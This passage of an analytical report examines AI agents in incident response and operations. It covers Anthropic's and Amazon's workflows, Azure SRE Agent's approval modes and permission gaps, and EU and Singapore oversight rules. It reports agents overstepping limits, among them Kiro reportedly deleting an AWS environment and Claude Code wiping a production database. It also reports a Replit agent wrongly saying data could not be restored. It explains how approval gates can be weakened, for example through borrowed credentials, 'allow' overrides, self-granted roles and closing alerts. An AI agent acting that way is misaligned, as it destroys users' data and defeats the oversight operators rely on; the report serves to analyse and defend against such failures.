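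The same weakness shows up in written reviews. Claude assembles the timeline of an incident well, but it settles on a single cause where engineers would find several, and it doesn't know the history behind old decisions, such as why nobody tested a backup database. Anthropic's engineers ask it to mark doubtful passages, and the review isn't official until a person has resolved them. Palcuie warns that unchecked reviews spread errors when Claude later draws on them, much as the stray comments did at Amazon. Claude marks only the passages it doubts, so a person still has to read the rest carefully for mistakes.

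### The two arrangements side by side

| | Amazon's Kiro team | Anthropic's reliability team |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the investigation | A ticket launches the agent | An engineer asks Claude, or hands it the alert on being paged |
| Who frames the question | The agent, guided by playbooks | The engineer, though Claude may go further |
| What the engineer reads | A finished diagnosis with links to the queries | Findings as they arrive, often with her own charts and logs |
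| Errors it should catch | Claims that the data don't support | False causes that the engineer recognises |
| Errors likely to get through | Causes the agent didn't consider | False causes that are new to the engineer |
| Cost at night | Waking to judge a diagnosis | Being awake to run the investigation |

The teams differ less than they appear to in the table. Palcuie recommends giving the alert to an agent when the page arrives, so that it has gathered evidence by the time the engineer reaches a computer five or ten minutes later. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, which promotes a related product, describes another team that uses Claude as first responder when the automatic testing of new code fails. In its example, a colleague messaged the on-call engineer at 10 p.m. about 44 tests that weren't running, and the engineer asked Claude what it saw. Claude traced the problem to a setting that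 someone had switched on that morning. Handling it by hand would have taken about an hour at the laptop.

Suppose the lost-cache fault occurred under Amazon's arrangement and no playbook covered it. An agent that made Claude's mistake would report a shortage of capacity and link to a chart that correctly shows requests doubling. The engineer could check every link and find nothing wrong, because the error is in what the agent inferred from the chart. Minutes after waking up, she would have to think of the cache herself.

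Under Anthropic's arrangement, Palcuie rejects the same answer because he has seen the fault many times, but he expects a new colleague to accept it. So directing the investigation doesn't protect an engineer who lacks the experience to doubt the result. It gives an experienced engineer more chances to object, because she sees each inference before the next one builds on it.

The fraud case favours letting the agent investigate beyond the question it was asked. Asking only for the line of code that failed might have produced a correct answer but left the 4,000 accounts unnoticed. He recommends telling Claude to be curious and to look at things he normally wouldn't, which is an easy way to avoid this problem when a human directs the work.

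Anthropic can have humans direct the work at night partly because few of its engineers work then. London hands over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m., and Palcuie gets up at 6 a.m. at worst. He contrasts this with a team of four who might answer pages at 3:00 and 4:30 and attend a meeting at 9:00. Such a team would gain far more from a finished diagnosis, but its tired engineers would also be less able to find a flaw in it.

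### Whether engineers should keep their manual skills

Both arrangements depend on an engineer who can recognise a wrong diagnosis. Palcuie worries that agents will use up that expertise without replacing it. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and she approves it and it works. In his view, senior engineers are good at incidents because earlier ones went badly for them. Juniors would lose the easy incidents they now practise on, and then face a serious one that the agent can't solve.

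Budichenko lists the same risks for junior and senior engineers. According to daily.dev's *Fixing Claude with Claude*, a summary of press coverage, Palcuie concluded that companies should keep training human engineers. But in the talk itself, he said he hadn't resolved the problem.

Google takes nearly the opposite position. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that as AI takes over routine repairs, engineers should design its safety by defining what agents may do, preparing the verified incidents that test them and governing how they behave. They consider it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual skills that can't keep pace with the growing volume of changes. The reasoning is that an hour spent setting a good limit protects every service the agent touches, while the same hour of repair practice protects only one, and only for as long as the engineer remembers it.

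That is convincing for carrying out repairs, since few people need to remember the exact command that drains a site if a tested tool can do it. It is much less convincing for diagnosis, because Google's design depends on people who can diagnose incidents. AI Operator hands over the incidents it can't explain, which are likely to be harder than average, and human experts verify the records Google measures the agent against. Someone who sets a limit on drains also has to understand how a drain can overload the remaining sites. Engineers have traditionally learned such things by handling incidents, and Google doesn't explain how future architects will learn them.

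Palcuie's worry is plausible but untested. The experiments on automation measured performance over hours or days, so they can't show whether an engineer's ability declines over years. An agent could even help engineers learn. With 250 investigations a month, a Kiro engineer can read far more worked examples, each with its queries attached, than she could ever have produced herself. But she may learn less from reading them than from investigating, since Endsley and Kiris found that people understand less when they process information passively.

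He also points out that small on-call teams fix the causes of their pages because they don't want to be woken again, and that an agent that handles the pages removes this incentive. He hopes that agents will take over routine repairs so that engineers have time for prevention, but the engineers would then have less reason to do it. A team could restore some of the incentive by counting the agent's repeated repairs and making somebody responsible for any fault that keeps returning.

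Much of the disagreement is about which faults the agent will leave unsolved. If engineers can foresee all of them, they can write a limit or a playbook for each, and manual practice matters little. If some are unforeseen, people have to diagnose them with less and less practice. An engineer who used to investigate 30 faults a month would have one or two left if an agent solved 95% of them.

Teams can practise diagnosis on closed incidents, so that customers don't have to wait. Once or twice a month, an engineer could work out the cause of a closed incident from the raw data before reading the agent's diagnosis. The team could include some incidents that the agent got wrong to test whether she can still catch its mistakes, and compare results over a year to see whether that ability is declining. It would have to save the logs and charts before they expire.

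## Approval and access in Azure SRE Agent and in an AWS outage

The Kiro team's diagnostic agent has read-only credentials, so it can't roll back a release, however high its confidence in the diagnosis, and nobody has to be available to refuse the change. Access limits determine what an agent can reach, while an approval gate determines whether it needs permission before using that access. A team can set one without the other. A gate fails when people approve bad changes, and an access limit fails when the agent can reach more than anyone had realised, which happens often.

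Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in applications on its cloud service, Azure, and can restart or resize them. The product treats approval and access as separate limits. According to *Run Modes*, a page of its manual, a change to Azure infrastructure has to satisfy both.

### How the two settings combine

Azure SRE Agent's run mode determines whether it needs approval to make a change. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a change and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft's manual also mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor, but its page on run modes lists only Review and Autonomous.

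Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that each agent has its own identity, separate from any employee's account, and that the customer chooses what that identity may do. An agent with Reader permissions can view resources, logs and measurements, while one with Privileged permissions can also change them. Reader is the default, and Microsoft recommends Privileged only once the customer trusts the agent's behaviour.

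A Reader-level agent can still make a change by borrowing someone's access. It asks an Administrator, the most powerful of the product's user roles, to lend it her credentials, and runs the command with those. In the March 2026 version of the manual, Microsoft set out what happens when the agent wants to change something:

| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has permission to make the change | Asks for approval, then acts | Acts |
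| The agent lacks permission | Asks for approval, then for an Administrator's credentials | Asks for an Administrator's credentials |

The agent changes a system without asking anyone in only one of the four cases. If a team chooses Autonomous mode by mistake, an agent with Reader access still has to stop and ask an Administrator before changing anything.

Borrowed credentials weaken that protection. During a deep investigation, the agent reuses them for every operation in the task, then returns to its own identity. An Administrator who lends her credentials for one restart may also be lending them for several later steps, and her access is probably much wider than the agent's.

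Every agent, even one with only Reader access, can acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription (the account that holds its Azure resources). An agent that misread the payment fault could hide the problem by closing the alert, without changing any server.

Some limits hold in every mode. The agent won't run delete or remove commands, and it can't use the commands for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys. Customers can also lock a resource against changes. But the built-in block may not cover every way of deleting a resource, since Microsoft's sample rules separately forbid deletions through kubectl, a tool for managing clusters of servers. Microsoft also lists the command that grants access roles among those the agent can run, so an agent with permission to use it could widen its own access.

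### Which setting for which environment

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. It recommends Autonomous mode for daily health checks, cost and usage reports, and incidents in staging and development, the copies of a system where engineers test their work. It likewise advises customers to start by giving the agent access to a single resource, extend that to one resource group for production, and open a whole subscription only for development and testing.

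The defaults are less cautious than this advice. A new agent starts in Review mode, but Microsoft now lists Autonomous as the default for response plans, which customers write to specify how the agent handles a certain kind of incident. The agent-wide mode applies only if a plan doesn't set its own. In March, plans defaulted to Review, and no plan could give the agent more autonomy than the agent-wide mode allowed. An engineer who remembers the old rule might set the agent to Review and assume that production is safe, even though a plan she created last week lets the agent restart servers without approval.

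Under Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, someone with the Author role can write response plans but can't approve actions such as a restart. Since each plan includes its own autonomy level, an Author can apparently authorise every future restart of a certain kind without having the right to approve a single restart. If so, the agent's access is what limits the damage from a badly written plan.

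Microsoft suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns the team always approves. Constant approval is a poor test of whether to switch, because it could also come from approval fatigue. Checking whether the faults stayed fixed would be better.

### A slow application at 3:47 in the morning

In Microsoft's example of Review mode, the agent finds that a production application is slow because its memory is nearly full. It proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows buttons marked "Approve" and "Deny". In the Autonomous version, a staging application has the same problem, and the agent restarts it without asking for approval, then reports the restart and that memory is back to normal.

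The request to the Administrator describes the disruption the restart will cause but not why memory use is high. In a longer example with more evidence, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. Memory use is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has released a new version recently, and the agent recalls that a restart resolved a similar incident on 15 January. The Administrator approves another restart, memory use drops to 42%, and the agent marks the incident as resolved.

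That last step is premature, as it would be for the payment service. The fault has come back since January, which is as much a reason to keep investigating as to restart again. Suppose memory was also at 42% when it began to climb at 1:30. If it climbs at the same rate after the restart, it will be back at 94% by about six in the morning, with the incident closed and nobody monitoring it. The Administrator could approve the restart but leave the incident open until someone has explained why memory is growing.

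Under the same assumption, memory would fill up about sixteen minutes after the alert. The agent has to investigate in that time, and the approval gate takes up some of it too, because an Administrator has to wake up, read the evidence and decide. Microsoft introduces the example as an incident that the agent handles "while you sleep", but that description doesn't fit Review mode.

### What Review mode leaves open

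Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the response plan. These actions can do lasting harm, because no one can take back an email that tells customers the payment service has recovered or a message that leaks private data.

Customers can control these actions with rules for individual tools. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that a rule can allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask first. An Administrator could, for example, require approval for the email tool. But an "ask" rule works only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the software approves the request automatically, so the agent could send emails that nobody had reviewed.

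"Allow" rules override "ask" rules, and a tool with an "allow" rule runs immediately even in Review mode. Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which Microsoft presents as a way to give an on-call engineer a temporary override. This seems to conflict with the principle that only Administrators approve changes, because an engineer without that role could allow the tool that runs restarts, and the agent could then use it without asking an Administrator. A company can prevent this by denying the tool everywhere, but then the agent can't use it even with approval.

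Hooks are a more flexible control. A hook is a check, either a script or a prompt to a language model, that runs before or after the agent uses a tool. A script that runs beforehand can make the agent wait for a person in either mode, so it is the better choice for emails and for changes that a person should always see first.

Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes several weaknesses in hooks. If a hook crashes, the agent goes ahead by default, so the customer has to choose the stricter setting for any check that matters. A hook that runs after the tool can record a deletion but can't prevent it. An Administrator's hook can also override a rule that denies a tool everywhere, although the system logs each override.

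Microsoft also warns against treating a list of forbidden commands as a security boundary. A script that looks for the usual form of a delete command will miss the same deletion if the agent writes the options differently or uses another tool. Access limits avoid this problem because an agent whose identity has no right to delete a database can't delete it, however it writes the command.

### Who may approve

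Only Administrators can approve a change in Review mode. Microsoft suggests giving this role to managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. It suggests making first responders Standard Users, who can ask the agent questions, run diagnostics and request actions.

Under that division, an engineer requests a repair and someone else approves it. But an Administrator can also request actions, and Microsoft describes no rule against approving one's own request. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator. On a small team, that may well be the engineer who answers the pages, who would then direct the investigation and approve the repair alone.

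Keeping the roles apart makes approval harder at night. The engineer has read the evidence but can't approve the restart, while the manager who can approve it has just woken up and seen none of it. This separation is probably too cautious for a restart that takes a minute, but it is reasonable for a change that could delete a customer's data.

### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on Amazon's cloud, stopped working properly in one region in mainland China. Few people outside Amazon seem to have noticed until February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused the interruption.

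The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes its account. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

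In a public rebuttal the next day, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can use). Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It added that the interruption affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

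| Question | The Financial Times and its sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the system? | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | No public confirmation or denial of the deletion |
| How long did it last? | About 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What went wrong? | Engineers let the agent act without intervening and without a second approval | A misconfigured role gave the engineer too much access |
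| Was there another outage? | Yes, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

Amazon's rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. So the two sides agree that there was a second event, but disagree about which part of the company it happened in.

No one disputes that the December interruption was confined to Cost Explorer in one region, or that an AI tool was involved. Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence. The engineer had more access than intended. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use.

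The two explanations are also compatible. An agent can be given too broad a role and then use it to delete something a careful engineer would have kept. It's hard to establish more than that, because AWS has never released its internal report on the cause, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't question them. Amazon knows what happened but has an interest in blaming the role rather than the agent.

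Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. Users can change this setting, and Amazon hasn't said how this engineer had set it. Either Kiro asked and the engineer approved the deletion, in which case the approval step failed, or the engineer had told Kiro to go ahead without asking, in which case there was no approval step. The senior employee's comment fits the second possibility better, though people might also say that an engineer who clicked "yes" without reading had not intervened.

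### How an agent escapes a two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, one engineer prepares a change and a colleague must approve it before it reaches production. Software usually enforces the rule by checking which account is making the request and whether that account needs a second approval.

When an agent uses an engineer's account, the software that checks permissions can't tell the two apart. If the engineer's role lets her make a change without a colleague's approval, the agent can do the same. This technically breaks no rule, but fewer people have thought about the change. One engineer would have written it and another would have read it before agents were used. Now the agent writes it and at most one engineer reads it, or nobody if she has turned off the agent's requests for approval.

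Counting the operator as the "second person" doesn't solve this, because she asked for the change, wants the problem fixed, and sees only what the agent shows her. A colleague who had not been working on the fault would be more likely to ask why the environment had to be deleted.

When an agent has its own identity, like those at Google and Microsoft, the software can apply a stricter rule and require a colleague's approval for any request from an agent, whoever started it. The log will also show which changes were the agent's. But a separate identity is not enough, because an agent with its own account and excessive permissions could do just as much damage as one that inherits them.

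The effect of Amazon's peer-review requirement for "production access" depends on what the colleague reviews, which Amazon hasn't explained. If the colleague reviews each change, a second engineer would have seen the plan to delete the environment and could have stopped it. But the colleague might only approve the engineer's permission to enter the system, in which case the agent could still delete the environment once the engineer had access.

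The Decoder argues that introducing these measures only after the event is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. This is partly fair, because correcting the misconfigured role would have been enough if the role were the whole problem. By also requiring a second person, Amazon implied that one engineer's judgment was not enough to protect production. But companies often add several safeguards after an incident, and a second person would also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with AI.

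Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that neither people nor AI should have so much access without peer review. In her view, the agent exposed an existing weakness.

Amazon faced the same argument in March over a later series of outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't its cause. It conceded that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. Whoever made the error, this was again a failure to limit access, or at least blast radius.

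### A course platform's deleted database

A smaller case is much better documented because the person responsible published an account of it. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills to more than 100,000 people. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains that he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS when the agent ran a command that wiped the infrastructure behind his course platform.

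The command was part of Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. A single command can build or remove a whole system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports the loss of two and a half years of records and the snapshots meant for recovering them. Grigorev eventually got the database back.

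Tom's Hardware also reports that he had decided to let the new website share infrastructure with the course platform, against Claude's advice. The advice was good, but Claude went on to run the destructive command. An agent that gives a sound warning early in a task may still act carelessly later.

Access should have been limited, since moving a website doesn't require permission to delete another project's database. Separate accounts for the two projects would have kept the courses out of reach. The snapshots also needed separate protection, because a backup that the same credentials can delete is of little use against this kind of mistake.

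Stricter approval might have helped, but only if Grigorev had recognized what the command covered when he reviewed it. He teaches Terraform, so he was well qualified to do so. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility for the failure, and the discussion treats access boundaries as more important than trying to block every dangerous command.

Replit, whose agent builds software for customers, reached a similar conclusion in July 2025 after the agent deleted data from the production database of a user named Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company then limited access by automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the live code.

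In that incident, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the old data wouldn't work, but he managed to recover it himself. Someone who approves a change often relies on the agent to say whether it can be undone. Here the agent's error made the damage look worse than it was, but it would be far more dangerous for an agent to say wrongly, before a deletion, that the data could be restored. The approver should therefore get this information from the backup system and not from the agent.

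### Whether any tool could have caused the outage

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the December interruption is correct in one respect, since an engineer with the same role could presumably have deleted the same environment by hand or with a faulty script. In each case, the fix is to correct the role and require a second person. Google's rule that no single tool may be able to take down production rests on the same reasoning.

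But the argument shows only that another tool could have done it, not how likely that was. A colleague can find a deletion in a script by reading it before it runs, whereas an agent chooses its steps while it works. The engineer may have asked Kiro to fix a problem without considering that it might delete the environment.

Many engineers have enough access to destroy a system. Companies tolerate this partly because an engineer who is about to delete a live service will usually stop and consider alternatives. If an agent is less likely to stop, giving it the same permissions is more dangerous. According to the newspaper, Kiro determined that deletion was the best option.

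Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It hasn't published how many changes people and agents make or how many go wrong, so nobody else can check. Even at the same error rate, an agent that makes more changes than an engineer would make more mistakes. If one change in 10,000 deleted something important, an engineer who makes ten changes a week would do this about once in nineteen years, and an agent that makes a hundred a week would do it about once in two years.

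The outage could have been both a user error and an AI error, since an event can have several root causes. The faulty role was one cause, because correcting it would have prevented the deletion or at least brought in a second person. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent's choice was another, because a less drastic repair would have kept the service running even with the faulty role. Amazon's argument is good advice about what to fix first, but it doesn't show that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. To show that, Amazon would have to release its internal report, including what the engineer asked Kiro to do and whether Kiro asked before it acted.

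## What the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework require of human oversight

Microsoft lets its customers choose how closely to supervise Azure SRE Agent, and Amazon wrote its own peer-review rule after the Cost Explorer outage. Companies that run electricity networks and some other essential services in the European Union will have less freedom, because the EU AI Act sets binding rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI deals specifically with agents but is only advisory.

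Suppose an electricity distributor buys a diagnostic agent that reads signals from its substations, looks for the cause of a fault, and can move load between power lines. A cloud company uses the same agent in its data centres, where it can route traffic away from a site and adjust the cooling.

### When the agent is high-risk

The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers "safety components" in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, says these are high-risk because a failure could endanger many lives and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. An agent that repairs an online shop's payment service would probably fall outside this entry, even if a bad restart lost the shop a lot of money.

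In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), for that classification the draft also requires the operator to have official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large distributor but not at a small one without that status.

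The EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. A system still qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second test covers systems that seem unrelated to safety.

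The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation and similar functions, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't claim the exclusion by calling the agent an efficiency tool if one wrong switching step could cut power to people who use medical equipment at home.

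The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists draft examples that make the cloud company's position fairly clear. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not. Draining a site resembles the systems that are not high-risk. Changing the cooling is closer to controlling the fire alarms, because overheating can damage equipment and injure people.

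The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. The Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, and another that warns the control centre of a coming outage. It reasons that the warning system doesn't act by itself, so a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

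That reasoning doesn't apply to the distributor's agent, which can move load and so cause an outage. The agent is probably high-risk if the distributor is a designated operator. If the distributor removed the agent's ability to make changes, the examples would support either classification.

Systems used only for cybersecurity are outside the entry. The Commission's example is a system that watches the grid's communication networks for intruders, alerts security staff, and has no connection to the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that looks for intruders and also moves load isn't used only for cybersecurity. A security agent that can disconnect a substation from the network is harder to classify, because a mistake might leave the control room unable to monitor or operate the substation.

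Classification also depends on how the provider, the company that develops or sells the system, describes its purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for almost any operations work can count as high-risk if use on a power grid is foreseeable. Forbidding such use in the terms of service doesn't avoid that classification if the sales material promotes it.

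The distributor can also legally become the provider by putting an ordinary operations agent in charge of grid settings. The original provider must then tell the distributor about the agent's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the distributor would have a provider's responsibilities without the information it most needs to fulfil them.

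### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement, such as having a trained engineer on every shift.

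Google's Actus adjusts oversight to context by referring risky requests to an engineer. But Google removes approvals as an agent earns more autonomy, whereas under Article 14 more autonomy is a reason for stronger oversight. A provider that removed approvals would therefore need to replace them with other measures.

The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

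- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The duty to provide a safe stop requires the provider to decide in advance whether an agent interrupted partway through a sequence of changes should complete it, reverse it, or hold at a safe intermediate point. A control that freezes every change could make the fault worse. For example, if the agent moves load in six steps and an engineer stops it after the third, one line may be carrying more power than it can handle.

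The rule on automation bias is much weaker. The provider must help people remain aware of the bias but doesn't have to show that they resist it. A warning in the manual and an hour of training might satisfy the rule, even if engineers then approve everything the agent proposes.

Article 14 has a two-person rule only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. An electricity or cloud operator that requires a colleague's approval for every production change therefore goes beyond what Article 14 requires.

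### Which arrangements would satisfy Article 14

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each change, and it doesn't specify who should start an investigation. So none of the four combinations of workflow and supervision is automatically legal or illegal. The judgments in this table apply the text to the distributor's agent, and no court has tested them.

| Arrangement | Would it satisfy Article 14? | What the answer depends on |
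|---|---|---|
| Human-directed, active supervision | Very probably | Whether the engineer understands the agent's limits and can interpret its evidence |
| Autonomous-proposal, active supervision | Probably | Whether she has the time and information to reject a proposal |
| Human-directed, passive supervision | Possibly | Whether she is watching and can stop the change safely |
| Autonomous-proposal, passive supervision | Uncertain | Whether anyone can notice and correct a wrong change before it does harm |

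The last arrangement, in which the engineer corrects a change after the agent has made it, is the hardest to judge. It can apparently count as oversight, because Article 14 mentions reversing an output. But if the agent moves electrical load in two seconds and the engineer reads about it the next morning, she had no real chance to intervene. She can still reverse the change, but people may have been without power all night.

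The distributor could argue that people oversee the agent by setting limits in advance, such as a maximum load it may move. Such limits may protect customers better than a tired engineer. The text requires that people can oversee the system during use, but it does not specify whether limits alone are enough. It also does not specify how soon after a change someone must be able to correct it.

An approval gate doesn't guarantee adequate oversight either. If the agent gives the engineer thirty seconds and one line of text, she can refuse the proposal but may not be able to interpret it correctly. She would have a better chance under a human-directed workflow, where she sees the evidence as it arrives, but Article 14 doesn't require the distributor to use one.

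### The people the deployer must assign

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may organise its own staff as it likes, provided it follows the provider's instructions.

An engineer lacks the required "authority" if they can see that the agent is about to overload a line but have to wake a manager to stop it. Microsoft's suggested roles raise this problem because they reserve approval for Administrators. Giving oversight to a manager who can approve changes but doesn't understand the fault would not meet the competence requirement.

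*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that companies often cite an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not what that person can do. Records of exercises in which the engineer recognised a bad proposal and stopped it safely would be much better evidence.

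The distributor must also monitor the agent. If the distributor has reason to think that using the agent as instructed creates a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Suspension is practical only if the engineers can still diagnose a grid fault without the agent, so the distributor has a legal reason to maintain that skill.

Deployers must keep the agent's automatically generated logs for at least six months if those logs are under their control. This requirement doesn't necessarily cover the charts and measurements the agent read. If those are gone after a month, an investigator could have a complete record of the agent's steps and still be unable to tell whether its diagnosis was right.

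### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a private distributor installs its agent in November 2027, the agent's exemption may depend on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant design change. An agent can behave quite differently with a new model even if its screens and permissions stay the same.

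The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to give providers practical ways to meet requirements such as effective oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, says their delay made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. Its May draft covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves guidance on the requirements for later. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, predicts that the Commission will finish this draft by the end of 2026. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

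Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even if their agents aren't high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty and specifies that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the agent framework, and the country's digital minister launched it on 22 January 2026. The government's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance that recommends technical and other measures. The framework sets no binding rules, although other laws may still apply.

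Singapore's framework also covers the agent that repairs a payment service, because it isn't limited to critical infrastructure. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should first choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should then define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve the agent's actions.

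Singapore's framework is more specific than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about agents that take actions. The distributor might let its agent read every substation and move small loads, require approval before it disconnects a line, and give it no access to the settings that protect equipment from overload. But the distributor would have to choose those boundaries itself, because the framework sets no numerical threshold for "significant".

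IMDA also addresses reviewers who approve by habit. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, it warns that people may over-trust a system that "has performed reliably in the past", as the engineer who had accepted thirty restarts did. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the framework recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring as well as checkpoints.

Mayer Brown also describes a recommendation that each agent have its own identity, tied to whoever supervises it. An agent that uses an engineer's account, as Kiro reportedly did before the Cost Explorer outage, wouldn't follow this recommendation. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) adds that organisations should train users well enough to maintain essential human skills.

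| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with penalties | Advice |
| Agents covered by the oversight rules | High-risk systems | Any agent an organisation deploys |
| Approval before a change | No general requirement | At significant checkpoints |
| Limits on access | Not among the abilities listed in Article 14 | Limits on tools, data and autonomy |
| Approval by habit | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Audits and real-time monitoring |
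| Ability to stop the agent | Required, with a safe state | Real-time monitoring recommended |

### Oversight in name only

Critics of Article 14 argue that legally requiring human oversight can create a false sense of safety. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the commentator Walter says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims there is no evidence that such oversight works.

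The second claim is too strong, because people do stop some harmful actions. But the testers who supervised Claude Code refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so a person's approval is poor evidence of safety. A company could also shift blame onto that person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, and Article 26 requires the person overseeing the system to have the necessary competence and authority. An engineer who has no time to read proposals, or no power to refuse them, wouldn't meet those requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act also has separate requirements for risk management, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 is partly meant for risks that remain after a provider has met them. But until standards or guidelines explain how to measure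 effectiveness, a company can claim that its oversight is effective without knowing how many errors its engineers catch.

The Commission's draft examples may even encourage nominal oversight. An anomaly detector can fall outside the high-risk category because a human operator checks its results. The distributor might argue that its agent also only helps an engineer decide, since she approves every change. If regulators accepted this, an approval gate would exempt the company from the rules meant to make her approval meaningful. The better reading is that an agent is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whether or not it has a gate. The final guidelines could settle this with an example of an agent that carries out changes after approval.

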